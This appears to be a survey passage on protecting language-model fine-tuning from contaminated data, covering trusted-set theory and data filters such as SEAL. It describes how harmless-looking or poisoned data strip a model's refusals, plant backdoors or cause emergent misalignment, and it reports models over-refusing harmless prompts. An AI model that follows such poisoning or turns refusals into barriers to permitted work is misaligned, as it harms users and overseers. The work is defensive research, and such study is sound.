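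A developer could use just two classes, acceptable and harmful, and estimate how often a filter mistakes one for the other. This estimate needs few trusted examples, but it would apply the same error rate to all harmful data, whereas the GPT-4 filter in Qi and colleagues' test missed only the identity-changing examples.

Gradient reweighting transfers more easily to fine-tuning because it needs only a loss and its gradient, but it may behave differently there. In the image experiments, the network has not yet learned the task, so the trusted loss is high and its gradient is strong. An aligned model may already give the trusted refusals high probability, which would make the trusted gradient weak from the first step. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues found that the weights stop filtering effectively when this gradient is weak. The dot product also compares whole responses, including their length,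 format and tone, so safe responses may not have similar gradients the way photographs of cats do.

Training on the trusted set alone is also less useful here. In label-noise research, the trusted and untrusted examples teach the same task, so a good enough trusted set can replace the rest. A trusted set of refusals does not teach a model to handle insurance claims, so the customer's data are still needed. Zhu and colleagues recommend training on the noisy data first and the trusted data afterwards. That approach still applies, and it is essentially the same as repairing a model after fine-tuning.

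The trusted-set sizes are the hardest findings to apply to fine-tuning. Figures such as 10, 25 or 250 trusted examples per class are useful when the classes are given and the trusted labels are correct. In a dataset of conversations, someone must first decide whether dangerous medical advice and dangerous tax advice are one kind of harm or two, and the size of the trusted set depends on that decision.

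## What a few verified examples can guarantee in theory

A theorem can give the number of trusted examples that is enough for every dataset meeting its conditions, including datasets designed by an adversary, while experiments on photographs show only how many were enough for those photographs. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a problem that looks much like contaminated fine-tuning. A learner has n data points. An unknown fraction α of them are honest, meaning they are independent draws from p*, the distribution the learner wants to know about. The other points can be anything, and an adversary may choose them after seeing the honest ones. In this setting, called the semi-verified model, the learner also has k points verified to come from p*. These verified points are a trusted set, and the contamination rate is 1 − α, which can be 90% or more.

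The learner has to assume something about the untrusted data. If α could be zero, an adversary could fill the large dataset with points unrelated to p*, and the learner would do just as well using only the verified points.

### From a mostly bad dataset to a short list

Even if half the data is clean, the learner may be unable to identify a single accurate answer. Suppose the task is to estimate the average of the clean points, and an adversary copies their distribution and shifts the copy far to one side. The dataset then has two identical clumps, and nothing in it shows which is real, but the learner can report the average of each. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate.

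A counting argument shows why the list can be short. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, set it out for honest points that form a round Gaussian cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and an unknown centre:

1. A proposed centre is plausible only if the dataset has enough points around it. Everywhere in space, the density of the data must be at least α times that of a cloud with this centre.
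2. Take several plausible centres that lie far apart, and assign each part of space to the nearest one. At least half of each cloud then falls in its own territory.
3. Each territory therefore holds at least α/2 of the dataset. The territories do not overlap, so there can be at most 2/α of them.

If 10% of the data are clean, the list has at most 20 entries, regardless of the number of dimensions. The adversary can add false entries, but each one takes at least 5% of the dataset.

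This list is coarse, because "far apart" in the proof means about 15 standard deviations when α is 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove that a list guaranteed to have an entry within a distance ε of the true centre must have a length L of about exp(c·ln²(1/α)/ε²), where c is a constant. Picking the right entry then takes on the order of ln(L)/ε² verified points, or ln²(1/α)/ε⁴. Estimating the centre from verified points alone would take about D/ε² of them in D dimensions, so the untrusted data help when D is large. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also needs more than e^L untrusted points, which is about 485 million for a list of 20.

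Untrusted data do not always reduce the number of verified points needed. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied data in which each point has its own known chance of corruption. For the average of a bounded quantity, such as a score between 0 and 1, they prove that an estimator can ignore every point whose chance of corruption is above some threshold and still have an error within a constant factor of the best possible. If nearly all the untrusted points are likely to be corrupt, only the verified ones remain useful.

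The main theorem of Charikar and colleagues applies to more than estimating averages. Each data point i has a loss f_i(w), where w is the model's parameters, and the aim is a low average loss under p*. The algorithm gives every point its own parameters w_i. It minimises the sum of the losses plus a penalty on the size of an ellipse that must contain all the w_i, so a bad point can affect the others only by stretching the ellipse. The algorithm then checks, for each point, whether some average of the parameters of at least αn/2 points fits it nearly as well as its own parameters do. Good points mostly pass because many others are like them. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fail and repeats the procedure until the ellipse is small. The proof shows that good points lose weight at most half as fast, on average, as the dataset as a whole.

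The final ellipse contains parameters whose average loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

S·r/√α

where r is the radius of the space of allowed parameters and S measures how widely the honest points' gradients spread in their most variable direction. The theorem requires convex losses, meaning that a straight line between two points on the loss surface never passes below it. With a stronger form of convexity, the algorithm can cluster the w_i and return a list, again with at most 2/α candidates.

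The guarantee is useful only when S·r/√α is small. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, Charikar and colleagues call their bound "essentially vacuous" because a classifier that guesses at random satisfies it.

### Picking from the list

Suppose there are L candidates and every loss lies between 0 and 1. The learner computes each candidate's average loss on n verified points and keeps the lowest. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that one candidate's measured loss is wrong by more than ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). The chance that this happens to any of the L candidates is at most L times as large. Setting that equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

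n = (2/ε²) ln(2L/δ)

If every measurement is within ε/2 of the truth, the chosen candidate is at most ε worse than the best one.

A much smaller number is enough if the loss is simply pass or fail and a candidate passes every check. A model that fails more than a fraction ε of the time passes n checks with probability at most (1−ε)^n, which is below exp(−εn). With L candidates, (1/ε) ln(L/δ) checks therefore suffice to rule out, with probability 1 − δ, that a candidate with a clean record fails more often than ε. For δ = 0.05:

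| Tolerance ε | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Clean record, 10 candidates | Clean record, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,200 | 1,660 | 53 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 4,800 | 6,640 | 106 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 120,000 | 166,000 | 530 | 760 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, having ten times as many candidates requires only 460 more verified points, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Tightening the tolerance increases the requirement far more.

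The learner must fix the list before looking at the verified points. Gradient reweighting breaks this rule because it uses the trusted set to choose among all possible weightings of the data. Even if each of 1,000 untrusted examples could only be included or excluded, there would be 2^1000 candidates, and the formula would require about 139,000 verified points. Reweighting did well in the image experiments with 100 to 1,000. The bound covers the worst case, so reweighting may still work with fewer points than the bound requires, but without a guarantee.

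### When the problem grows and the verified set does not

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, gave a case in which the number of verified answers does not depend on the size of the problem. There are n items, each with a true answer of yes or no. Each reviewer judges r items at random. A fraction α of the reviewers are reliable and get each item wrong with probability p, while the rest may collude. Given the true answers for a fixed number of random items, the learner can recover nearly all the others whenever

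α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If reliable reviewers make no mistakes and each reviewer judges ten items, one reliable reviewer in 1,000 is enough to narrow the possible solutions to a limited number of clusters of similar solutions, however many items there are. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible answer sheets. If more than one reviewer in 1,024 is reliable, the correct sheet for any ten items makes up more than 1/1,024 of the sheets submitted. Some other sheet must then make up less than 1/1,024, so the learner can rule it out. Repeating this for every group of ten items leaves only the clusters. The proof's limit on their number is about 7 × 10²¹ if solutions in a cluster agree on 95% of items, but the natural logarithm of that limit is only about 50. If exactly one reviewer in 1,024 is reliable, the unreliable reviewers can make every sheet equally common, and the data then contain no information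 about which sheet is correct.

The theorem requires a vast amount of untrusted data, on the order of n^r reviewers for n items and r reviews each. With 1,000 items and ten reviews each, that is 10³⁰ reviewers. The guarantee also allows a small fraction of wrong answers, and getting every item right can take a number of verified answers proportional to n.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) proves a similar result for classifiers trained on labels from a crowd that may be 80% adversarial. If the honest workers never err and more than 80% of the crowd agree on a label, at least one honest worker is among them, so the label is right. The learner can save its verified labels for examples with less agreement, where the true label exposes many bad workers at once. The number of verified labels needed stays constant as the training set grows. The proof allows honest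 workers to make some mistakes, but it assumes that only the labels are corrupt. That assumption can fail in fine-tuning, because a customer who uploads a training file writes the prompts as well as the responses.

### Checking a model is cheaper than learning one

A developer may already have a model and only want to know whether it is good. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) introduced a formal version of this task. A powerful but untrusted party proposes a model to a verifier who has few labelled examples. With high probability, the verifier must either reject or end up with a model whose error is at most ε above the lowest error achievable in a given class, even if the other party lies.

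*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a protocol in which the untrusted party sends a model and a full description of the data distribution. The verifier uses its own examples to test whether every model in the class has roughly the same error rate under the description as under the true distribution. If so, the verifier can work out from the description alone whether the proposed model is close to the best. For models that answer "yes" inside k intervals on a line, checking takes on the order of √k/ε² examples, while learning takes k/ε². With 10,000 intervals, checking takes 100 times fewer examples, ignoring constants. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) gives a verifier for functions that depend on only k of their n inputs. It needs on the order of 2^k random examples, however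 large n is.

Checking does not always take so few examples. Mutreja and Shafer prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that it takes at least on the order of √v/ε² examples. Here v is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

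Most of those verified examples are needed to show that no other model in the class does much better. A developer who only wants to know how often one finished model misbehaves doesn't need them. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) verified examples are enough to measure a single model's average loss to within ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 examples, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

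### Which premises survive in fine-tuning

In the semi-verified model, the verified points come from the same distribution as the honest part of the large dataset. In fine-tuning they usually do not. For example, the trusted set may consist of refusals while the customer's file contains only mathematics problems and harmful examples. The fraction of the file that matches the trusted set, α, is then zero, so the theory gives no guarantee. The developer could make the distributions match by checking a random sample of the customer's own examples instead, but would then be selecting the model that is best at mathematics, not the safest one.

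The distribution that matters is the one of requests the model will receive in use, which can be far from p*. For example, if no honest example contains a backdoor's trigger, a model can have the lowest possible average loss under p* and still misbehave whenever the trigger appears.

The proof that the list contains a good model also fails. It rests on the intuition that bad data either resemble the good data and shift the result only slightly, or differ enough to stand out. The harmless-looking examples that He and colleagues selected resembled good data and still did a great deal of damage. Large neural networks also do not have convex losses, so averaging the parameters that suit different examples may not produce a working model. Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee improves little as the data get cleaner. Cutting contamination from 50% to 0.1% improves S·r/√α only by a factor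 of about 1.4, and Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose when nearly all the data are honest. Souly and colleagues planted working backdoors at contamination rates below 0.1%.

Developers therefore have to build the candidate list themselves, using models such as copies saved during training, models trained on differently filtered data, and the original model. The selection bound holds for any such list. If contamination has damaged every candidate, even the best one will be bad, but the developer will probably see this in its measured loss and can reject them all.

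The loss must also capture what the developer means by alignment. The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, so it does not apply to the training loss, −log p. It does apply to a judge's verdict of harmful or harmless, but the guarantee is then about the judge's opinion. If two scoring methods disagree, as they did in He et al., more verified prompts will not make them agree. The average loss can also be low when a model fails on rare requests. A model that gives dangerous answers only to one kind of request, making up 5% of the total, has an average loss of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the bound allows choosing that model over a flawless one.

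The candidate-selection bound still holds, because it needs neither convexity nor any assumption about the untrusted data. It requires a list of candidates fixed in advance, verified prompts that are a random sample of the requests that matter, and a judge the developer trusts. Small trusted sets give weak guarantees. With 50 verified prompts and ten candidates, the bound guarantees a choice within 0.49 of the best, which is close to useless. If one candidate answers all 50 safely, the developer can be 95% confident that its harmful response rate is below 11%, provided that none of the 50 prompts were used to train it.

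## Selecting fine-tuning data with a trusted set

Before fine-tuning a language model, a developer can use trusted examples to decide which untrusted ones to keep. Some methods discard data that conflict with examples of good behaviour, and others discard data that resemble examples of harm. Filters built on good examples have used 25,000 to 112,000 of them, whereas He and colleagues used ten harmful answers and ten refusals to rank harmless-looking data.

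### How SEAL ranks examples

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applied bilevel selection to the fine-tuning of aligned models. Their method gives each of N untrusted examples z_i a score ω_i and converts the scores into positive weights σ_i(ω) that add up to one. Let T(θ) be the average loss on the trusted set of a model with parameters θ, and let

U(θ, ω) = (1/N) Σ σ_i(ω) ℓ(θ; z_i)

be its weighted loss on the untrusted data. The two-level problem is then to

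minimise T(θ*(ω)) over ω, where θ*(ω) minimises U(θ, ω) over θ

In other words, a model trained only on the weighted untrusted data should also predict the trusted answers well. An exact solution would be too costly, so Shen and colleagues replace the two levels with one objective, which they minimise over θ and ω together:

(1 − γ) T(θ) + γ [U(θ, ω) − min_θ′ U(θ′, ω)]

The bracketed term measures how far θ falls short of the best possible fit to the weighted untrusted data, and it acts as a penalty. A larger γ, which lies between 0 and 1, brings the solution closer to that of the original problem.

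The algorithm trains two copies of the model. One copy, θ, learns from the trusted set and the weighted untrusted data, and the other, θ̂, learns from the weighted untrusted data alone. For each untrusted example z_j that comes up, the scores change by

ω ← ω − α [ℓ(θ; z_j) − ℓ(θ̂; z_j)] ∇σ_j(ω)

where α is the step size. Suppose an answer about breaking into a car has a loss of 2.0 under θ and 1.2 under θ̂. Fitting the trusted set has made this answer harder to predict, so the gap of 0.8 pushes its rank down. If θ predicts an example better than θ̂ does, the example moves up. At the end the developer keeps a chosen share of the ranking, such as the top 80%, and fine-tunes the original model on that.

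Two copies of a large model take a lot of memory, so by default the experiments used a variant that drops the second copy, θ̂. This variant assumes that a big enough model could fit every untrusted example perfectly, and so sets the second loss to zero. An example's score then falls in proportion to ℓ(θ; z_j) alone. A high loss may mean that an example conflicts with the trusted set, or only that its answer is hard to predict, and the update cannot distinguish the two without the second copy. Meta-Weight-Net had the same problem with difficult photographs.

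In the main experiment, γ started at zero and grew by 0.03 with each of three passes, so the trusted data had more than 90% of the weight in every update of θ. With these settings, the method is close to fine-tuning a model on the trusted set and then ranking the untrusted examples by how badly the model predicts them.

### What 112,000 trusted examples achieved

Shen and colleagues built the contaminated set from 90,000 ordinary instructions and answers from SlimOrca, a public collection, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges, for a contamination rate of about 20%. These exchanges came from conversations in which people hired by Anthropic had tried to get harmful answers from a model. The trusted set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, so it was as large as the contaminated set, and it consisted of ordinary instructions rather than refusals.

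This setup makes selection easier than it would usually be in practice. The trusted examples come from the same source as the good part of the contaminated set, a match that the theory of verified data assumes but a fine-tuning provider seldom has. A developer with 112,000 checked examples of the same kind could train on those and discard the contaminated set. The cut-off was also favorable. Keeping 80% of 112,000 examples leaves 89,600, almost exactly the number of ordinary ones, but a developer does not normally know the contamination rate.

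The results are win rates against a model fine-tuned on all the data, with GPT-4 comparing the answers. A win rate of 50% means no difference. HEx-PHI is the set of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues compiled.

| Win rate (%) | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B, ordinary tasks | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of the data | 56.3 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| SEAL's top 80% | 69.3 | 53.9 | 61.5 |
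| All data plus 2–3% safety examples | 64.5 | 54.2 | 62.9 |
| SEAL's top 80% plus 3% safety examples | 77.3 | 53.9 | 64.9 |

On Llama-3-8B, SEAL beat random selection by 13 points on harmful requests and did no worse on ordinary tasks. A win rate doesn't measure how much harm remained. In one comparison that Shen and colleagues print, both models decline to help hack a company, and the one that loses goes on to recommend online tutorials. The method in the third row weakens the case for selection, because it only required mixing about 2,200 to 3,400 safety examples into the contaminated file. It did somewhat worse than SEAL on one model and slightly better on the other. Combining it with SEAL gave the best results on both models.

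SEAL's advantage over random selection also disappeared in two other tests. On Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model, random selection scored 55.5% on HEx-PHI and SEAL scored 54.5%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with fine-tuning data that contained no planted harm, random selection scored 53.5% and SEAL scored 52.6%. The trusted set in the second test was 49,900 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. This was an odd choice of standard for safe behaviour, because Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca weakens refusals.

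### When random selection does as well

Shen and colleagues also varied the share of data they kept, using Merlinite-7B and two smaller models to train the selector. The table shows the gain in win rate over training on all the data, averaged over HEx-PHI and a second safety test.

| Share of data kept | SEAL, Phi-3 as selector | SEAL, Pythia as selector | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.1 | 15.7 | 5.0 |
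| 20% | 14.2 | 14.5 | 15.2 |

Keeping a random fifth of the data improved safety as much as keeping the fifth that SEAL selected. The one-point differences in the bottom row are within sampling error, which can move a win rate by nearly three points on a test of 330 requests. A random fifth has the same contamination rate as the full set, but it contains four fifths fewer unsafe examples (about 4,400 remain) and requires four fifths less training (3 hours instead of 16). Either reduction could account for the safety gain, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

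A developer who can discard most of the data may therefore get this much protection without any trusted data. In this case, the loss on ordinary tasks was small, with a gain of 2.9 points from a random fifth and 3.3 to 4.7 from a fifth chosen by SEAL. The trusted set matters more to a developer who wants to keep most of the data, because it made a difference of 11 to 14 points when 80% was kept. The result does not show that a random fifth is safe, because the comparison is with a model trained on 22,000 unsafe examples, which is easy to improve on.

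SEAL's best fifth should have contained far fewer unsafe examples than a random fifth, so it is still puzzling that it did no better. The ranking by loss may be part of the reason. The top-ranked examples that Shen and colleagues print are simple questions with predictable answers, such as whether Billy, who works out daily, can throw a rock farther than Mary. A harmless sentence giving the location of the European University Association's headquarters ranks near the bottom, next to advice on training a dog to attack people. A ranking like this would remove many unsafe examples, but only partly because they are unsafe.

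### Later versions of bilevel selection

Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, proved a theorem that compares selection with mixing. Mixing here means minimising

ρ U(θ) + (1 − ρ) T(θ)

with equal weights on all untrusted examples. Two gaps determine the outcome. Δ_U is the lowest untrusted loss among models that fit the trusted set as well as possible, and Δ_T is the smallest increase in trusted loss among models that fit the untrusted data as well as possible. Selection reaches a lower trusted loss than mixing whenever

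ρ > Δ_T / (Δ_U + Δ_T)

For example, if Δ_T is 0.2 and Δ_U is 0.6, selection outperforms mixing once the untrusted data have more than a quarter of the weight. The proof assumes that the model could fit every untrusted example perfectly, and that some but not all of them are compatible with the best fit to the trusted set. Under these assumptions, the optimal weights fall entirely on compatible examples, while mixing always leaves some weight on incompatible ones.

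The theorem doesn't involve the size of the trusted set, so it doesn't help in choosing that size. It also concerns loss on the trusted examples themselves, and training on those alone would reach the same minimum. Selection adds a good fit to the untrusted data that is compatible with the trusted set. Compatibility is a weak condition for a model that can fit anything, because a harmful example counts as useful as long as no trusted example contradicts it. If the trusted set omits a kind of harm, selection can therefore satisfy the theorem and still keep harmful examples of that kind.

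For their safety experiment, Xiao and colleagues reused SEAL's contaminated data and its trusted set of over 100,000 examples. The loss on held-out trusted data was 0.94 after training on the contaminated set alone, 0.88 with equal mixing and 0.85 with selection. Selection discards a harmful question together with its answer, although the question could have taught the model to refuse. Xiao and colleagues therefore extended the method to keep the question and train on a new answer written by the current model. Applying this extension to the lowest-ranked tenth of the data lowered the loss to 0.82. These are prediction losses on ordinary instructions and don't measure how often the models answered harmful requests.

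*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does measure unsafe answers. It started with 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors from an online consultation service. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated only 28% of the answers as relatively safe for patients. The model then rewrote 45,000 answers, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these, which became the trusted set. The contaminated set contained the other 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 original ones with high risk scores. As with SEAL, the trusted set was as large as the contaminated set, the contamination rate was 20%, and the method kept 80% of the contaminated set.

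Shi and colleagues changed SEAL's objective because they found that its weights pile up on a few examples. On SEAL's own data, the top 5% of examples held 42% of the total weight. Most of the rest had weights so close to zero that their order meant little, which is a problem when the cut-off comes at 80%. Their remedy is an extra term

λ Σ q_i log q_i

where q_i is example i's share of the total weight and λ sets the strength of the term. The sum is lowest when all shares are equal, so minimising it spreads the weight out. With λ = 1 the top 5% held 13%.

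| Safe answers to patients (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 untrusted examples | 57.3 | 79.8 |
| Random 20,000 | 62.9 | 81.8 |
| SEAL's top 20,000 | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| Top 20,000 with spread-out weights | 69.3 | 85.6 |

Even with the best method, 31% of the answers from one model and 14% from the other were unsafe, according to a judge model that agreed with clinicians on 89% of a sample. The ranking of the methods is not very reliable. Removing a random fifth of the data raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers by 5.6 points without changing the contamination rate, which is more than the 4.6-point gap between SEAL and the new method, and every result comes from a single random seed. The ranking was the same for both models, which is some reassurance.

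Coverage in this study was about as good as it could be, because the instructions for rewriting the answers followed the same five risk categories as the safety test. The trusted answers helped more when Shi and colleagues also trained on them than when they used them only to guide selection. Training on the 25,000 reviewed answers together with the selected 20,000 raised the share of safe answers to 74.7% for Llama and 86.3% for Qwen. The study did not compare this with training on the 25,000 reviewed answers alone, the baseline that proved hard to beat in the label-noise experiments with pretrained language models.

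Neither Shen and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set while keeping everything else fixed. The 112,000 and 25,000 trusted examples are the amounts they had, and a tenth as many might have worked nearly as well. But even these amounts are far too small for a guarantee. For 112,000 decisions to keep or drop an example, the formula for choosing among candidates would require about 15.5 million verified examples at a tolerance of 0.1.

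### Starting from examples of harm

A filter that starts from harmful examples only has to detect what they have in common. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for data that look harmless but make a fine-tuned model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Its reference set is a small number of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

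A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the text into a list of numbers called a representation. To find the layer that matters most for refusing, Li and colleagues strengthened or weakened each layer's parameters by 10 or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In Llama-3-8B the 13th layer had the largest effect. They averaged that layer's representations of the harmful answers and of the refusals, and scored each untrusted example z by

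cos(r_z, r_harm) − cos(r_z, r_safe)

where r_z is the example's representation and cos measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. Because both averages come from the same requests, the subtraction largely cancels the topic and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. Scoring by similarity to the harmful answers alone worked less well.

Li and colleagues tested each method by fine-tuning models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked as most damaging, since a good method should find examples that do a lot of damage. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test. The rate rose to 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples and to 39.0% after training on the 1,000 that the layer-based filter picked. With the 1,000 that SEAL ranked as most damaging, it was 13.0%, lower than with random examples.

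Li and colleagues blame the size of SEAL's trusted set, which they say makes it inevitable that some of its data weaken refusals. Another, simpler reason is probably that many of the damaging examples resemble good instruction data. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that the layer-based filter ranked as most damaging to Llama-3.1, 872 had answers written as lists of points, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000. Long, orderly answers are typical of good instruction data. A model fitted to 112,000 ordinary instructions will predict such answers well, so SEAL has no basis for ranking them low.

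Finding damaging examples is easier than preventing damage. In a second test, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical and mathematical data, removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from each dataset, and fine-tuned three models on the remainder. Compared with removing 2,000 at random, the filter lowered the harmful response rate by 4 to 6 percentage points in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and by less than one point in the other five. The models still gave harmful answers to between 10% and 32% of the test requests. Li and colleagues accept that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, and that their results depend on the choice of references. The method does need much less compute than SEAL. Ranking Alpaca took half an hour on one processor, while SEAL needed six hours on eight.

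Most of the words in a harmful text are harmless, which makes such texts hard to detect with any filter based on similarity. Instructions for making a poison contain articles, polite phrases and true facts about chemistry, and all of these affect the representation. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* proposes comparing the training data with a small set of unsafe references, with the contribution of such neutral words removed from both. In tests on detecting gender bias and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), the method outperformed earlier approaches, most of which were moderation classifiers (models trained to label text as safe or unsafe).

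### Refusals that look like harm

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding comparison of such filters, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used each method to rank the whole set. The reference examples came from the same collections as the hidden ones, so they covered the harm almost perfectly. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples come first and about 0.01 if the order is random. In a second version, the ordinary data also contained refusals of harmful requests, which many developers add to keep a model safe.

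| Ranking method | Without refusals in the data | With refusals in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (cosine similarity of gradients), Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Dot product of gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (moderation classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (moderation classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

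Without refusals in the data, comparing representations was almost perfect and clearly better than the best classifier. With refusals, it fell well behind, because a refusal to explain bomb-making shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with an explanation. The two classifiers' performance hardly changed, but they had been trained on large numbers of labelled examples, so a developer who uses one is relying on someone else's trusted set and on what that set covers.

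A developer who plans to mix refusals into the file should run a similarity filter first, because a filter run afterward will remove many of the refusals. The references should include refusals as well as harmful answers. The methods in the benchmark measured similarity to unsafe references only. A score that subtracts similarity to refusals, as Li and colleagues' does, ought to confuse refusals with harmful answers less often, but Jiao and colleagues did not test such a score.

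The benchmark is also relevant to gradient reweighting, which relies on dot products. A dot product depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction, so a few examples with large gradients can dominate the ranking. Methods that compare only direction did better throughout. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retrained. The resulting models were safer, but the file contained up to 100 unsafe examples, so most of them could have remained.

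References can also come from a fine-tuned model that already behaves badly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model that, during a late stage of training, began to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The company's researchers used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to trace the behaviour to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* traces harmful content and planted backdoors to their sources in a similar way, using gradients of the model's representations. This approach needs no references in advance, but somebody must first notice the bad behaviour, and the model must then be retrained.

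### Choosing between safe and harmful references

Harmful references take less work to produce and check than safe ones. Ten or a few dozen can be enough to rank the examples in a training file, a model without safety training can write them, and a non-specialist can usually confirm that they are harmful. Safe references have to represent everything the developer wants to keep, and checking them may require experts, as it did for the 25,000 medical answers.

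Harmful and safe references fail on different data. Harmful references catch only data that resembles them. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor made a model answer in German, and no collection of harmful answers would have picked out a polite German reply. A trusted set of English conversations very likely would have, since a model fitted to it would predict German text badly. But the same set would also rank an honest customer's Portuguese file low. Safe references flag unusual data, whether good or bad, and miss examples that do damage but look like ordinary good data. Li and colleagues' filter did much better than SEAL on such examples.

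Subtly wrong advice is hard for both approaches to detect. It reads like good advice, so a general collection of safe conversations is unlikely to expose it, and it has little in common with harmful examples such as instructions for a crime. The medical study made progress on such advice only with 25,000 reviewed answers from the same field. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* traces emergent misalignment to individual examples, which may eventually show what a filter should detect.

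Whichever references a developer chooses, the number of harmful examples that get through can matter more than the share the filter catches. A filter that removes 90 of 100 openly harmful examples leaves ten, and Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on only ten such examples. Mixing in ordinary data may offer little protection. SEAL's experiment had 22,000 unsafe examples, so a filter that caught 99% of them would leave 220.

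## How many trusted examples to mix into fine-tuning, and which

Mixing trusted examples into the training set is a way to counteract the harmful ones that a filter misses. The usual advice is to add about 3%, a figure from a 2023 experiment with no planted harmful data.

### Where the figure of 3% comes from

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model without safety training, to follow instructions, using 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The model learned to follow harmful instructions too. The researchers checked 50 responses by hand and found 44 unsafe. They then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. To make these, they started with questions people had used to try to get harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly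 refusals, which the researchers reviewed.

Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. That is 2.5 to 5% of the ordinary data, though the abstract gives the figure as 3%. With 500 safety examples, the model's responses to malicious instructions averaged 1.22 on a harm scale from 0 to 4. Two other models gave similar results, and scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

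Adding too many safety examples made the model overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of these prompts as unsafe. Since 500 examples already gave good protection, the useful range was fairly narrow. The researchers suspect that their safety data contained too few harmless prompts of this sort.

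Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). So a trusted set can include the right kind of harm but still cover it incompletely if the examples all use one phrasing.

The 3% figure is the share of examples that will teach refusal to a model that never had it, when nothing else in the file teaches the opposite. With contaminated data, the trusted examples also have to counteract the harmful ones.

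### Ordinary examples against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested mixing on files that contained only bad examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned open model from Alibaba, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and did the same with subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They interleaved each file with ordinary examples, which were harmless requests and helpful answers from the public WildGuardMix dataset. They added between 1% of the file's size (54 examples) and 50% (2,700).

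They chose these ordinary examples either at random or with a score. The score compares how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones predict an example's answer:

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

L_al is the aligned model's average loss per token, L_mis is the average for the misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops a few very predictable answers from dominating. If the aligned model's loss on an answer is 0.8 and the misaligned models' is 1.2, the score is 0.5, ignoring ε. An answer with losses of 2.0 and 2.4 has the same gap but scores 0.2. A high score marks an answer that becomes much harder for a model to predict once the model is misaligned, so training on it should move the model back toward alignment. The researchers trained the misaligned models on fields other than the one under test, because a provider will not have seen a customer's file in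 advance. They also removed refusals from the selected examples because they noticed that refusals made the model's general answers less coherent.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers, first to general open-ended questions and then to held-out questions from the same field as the bad data. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for random examples and the second for selected ones.

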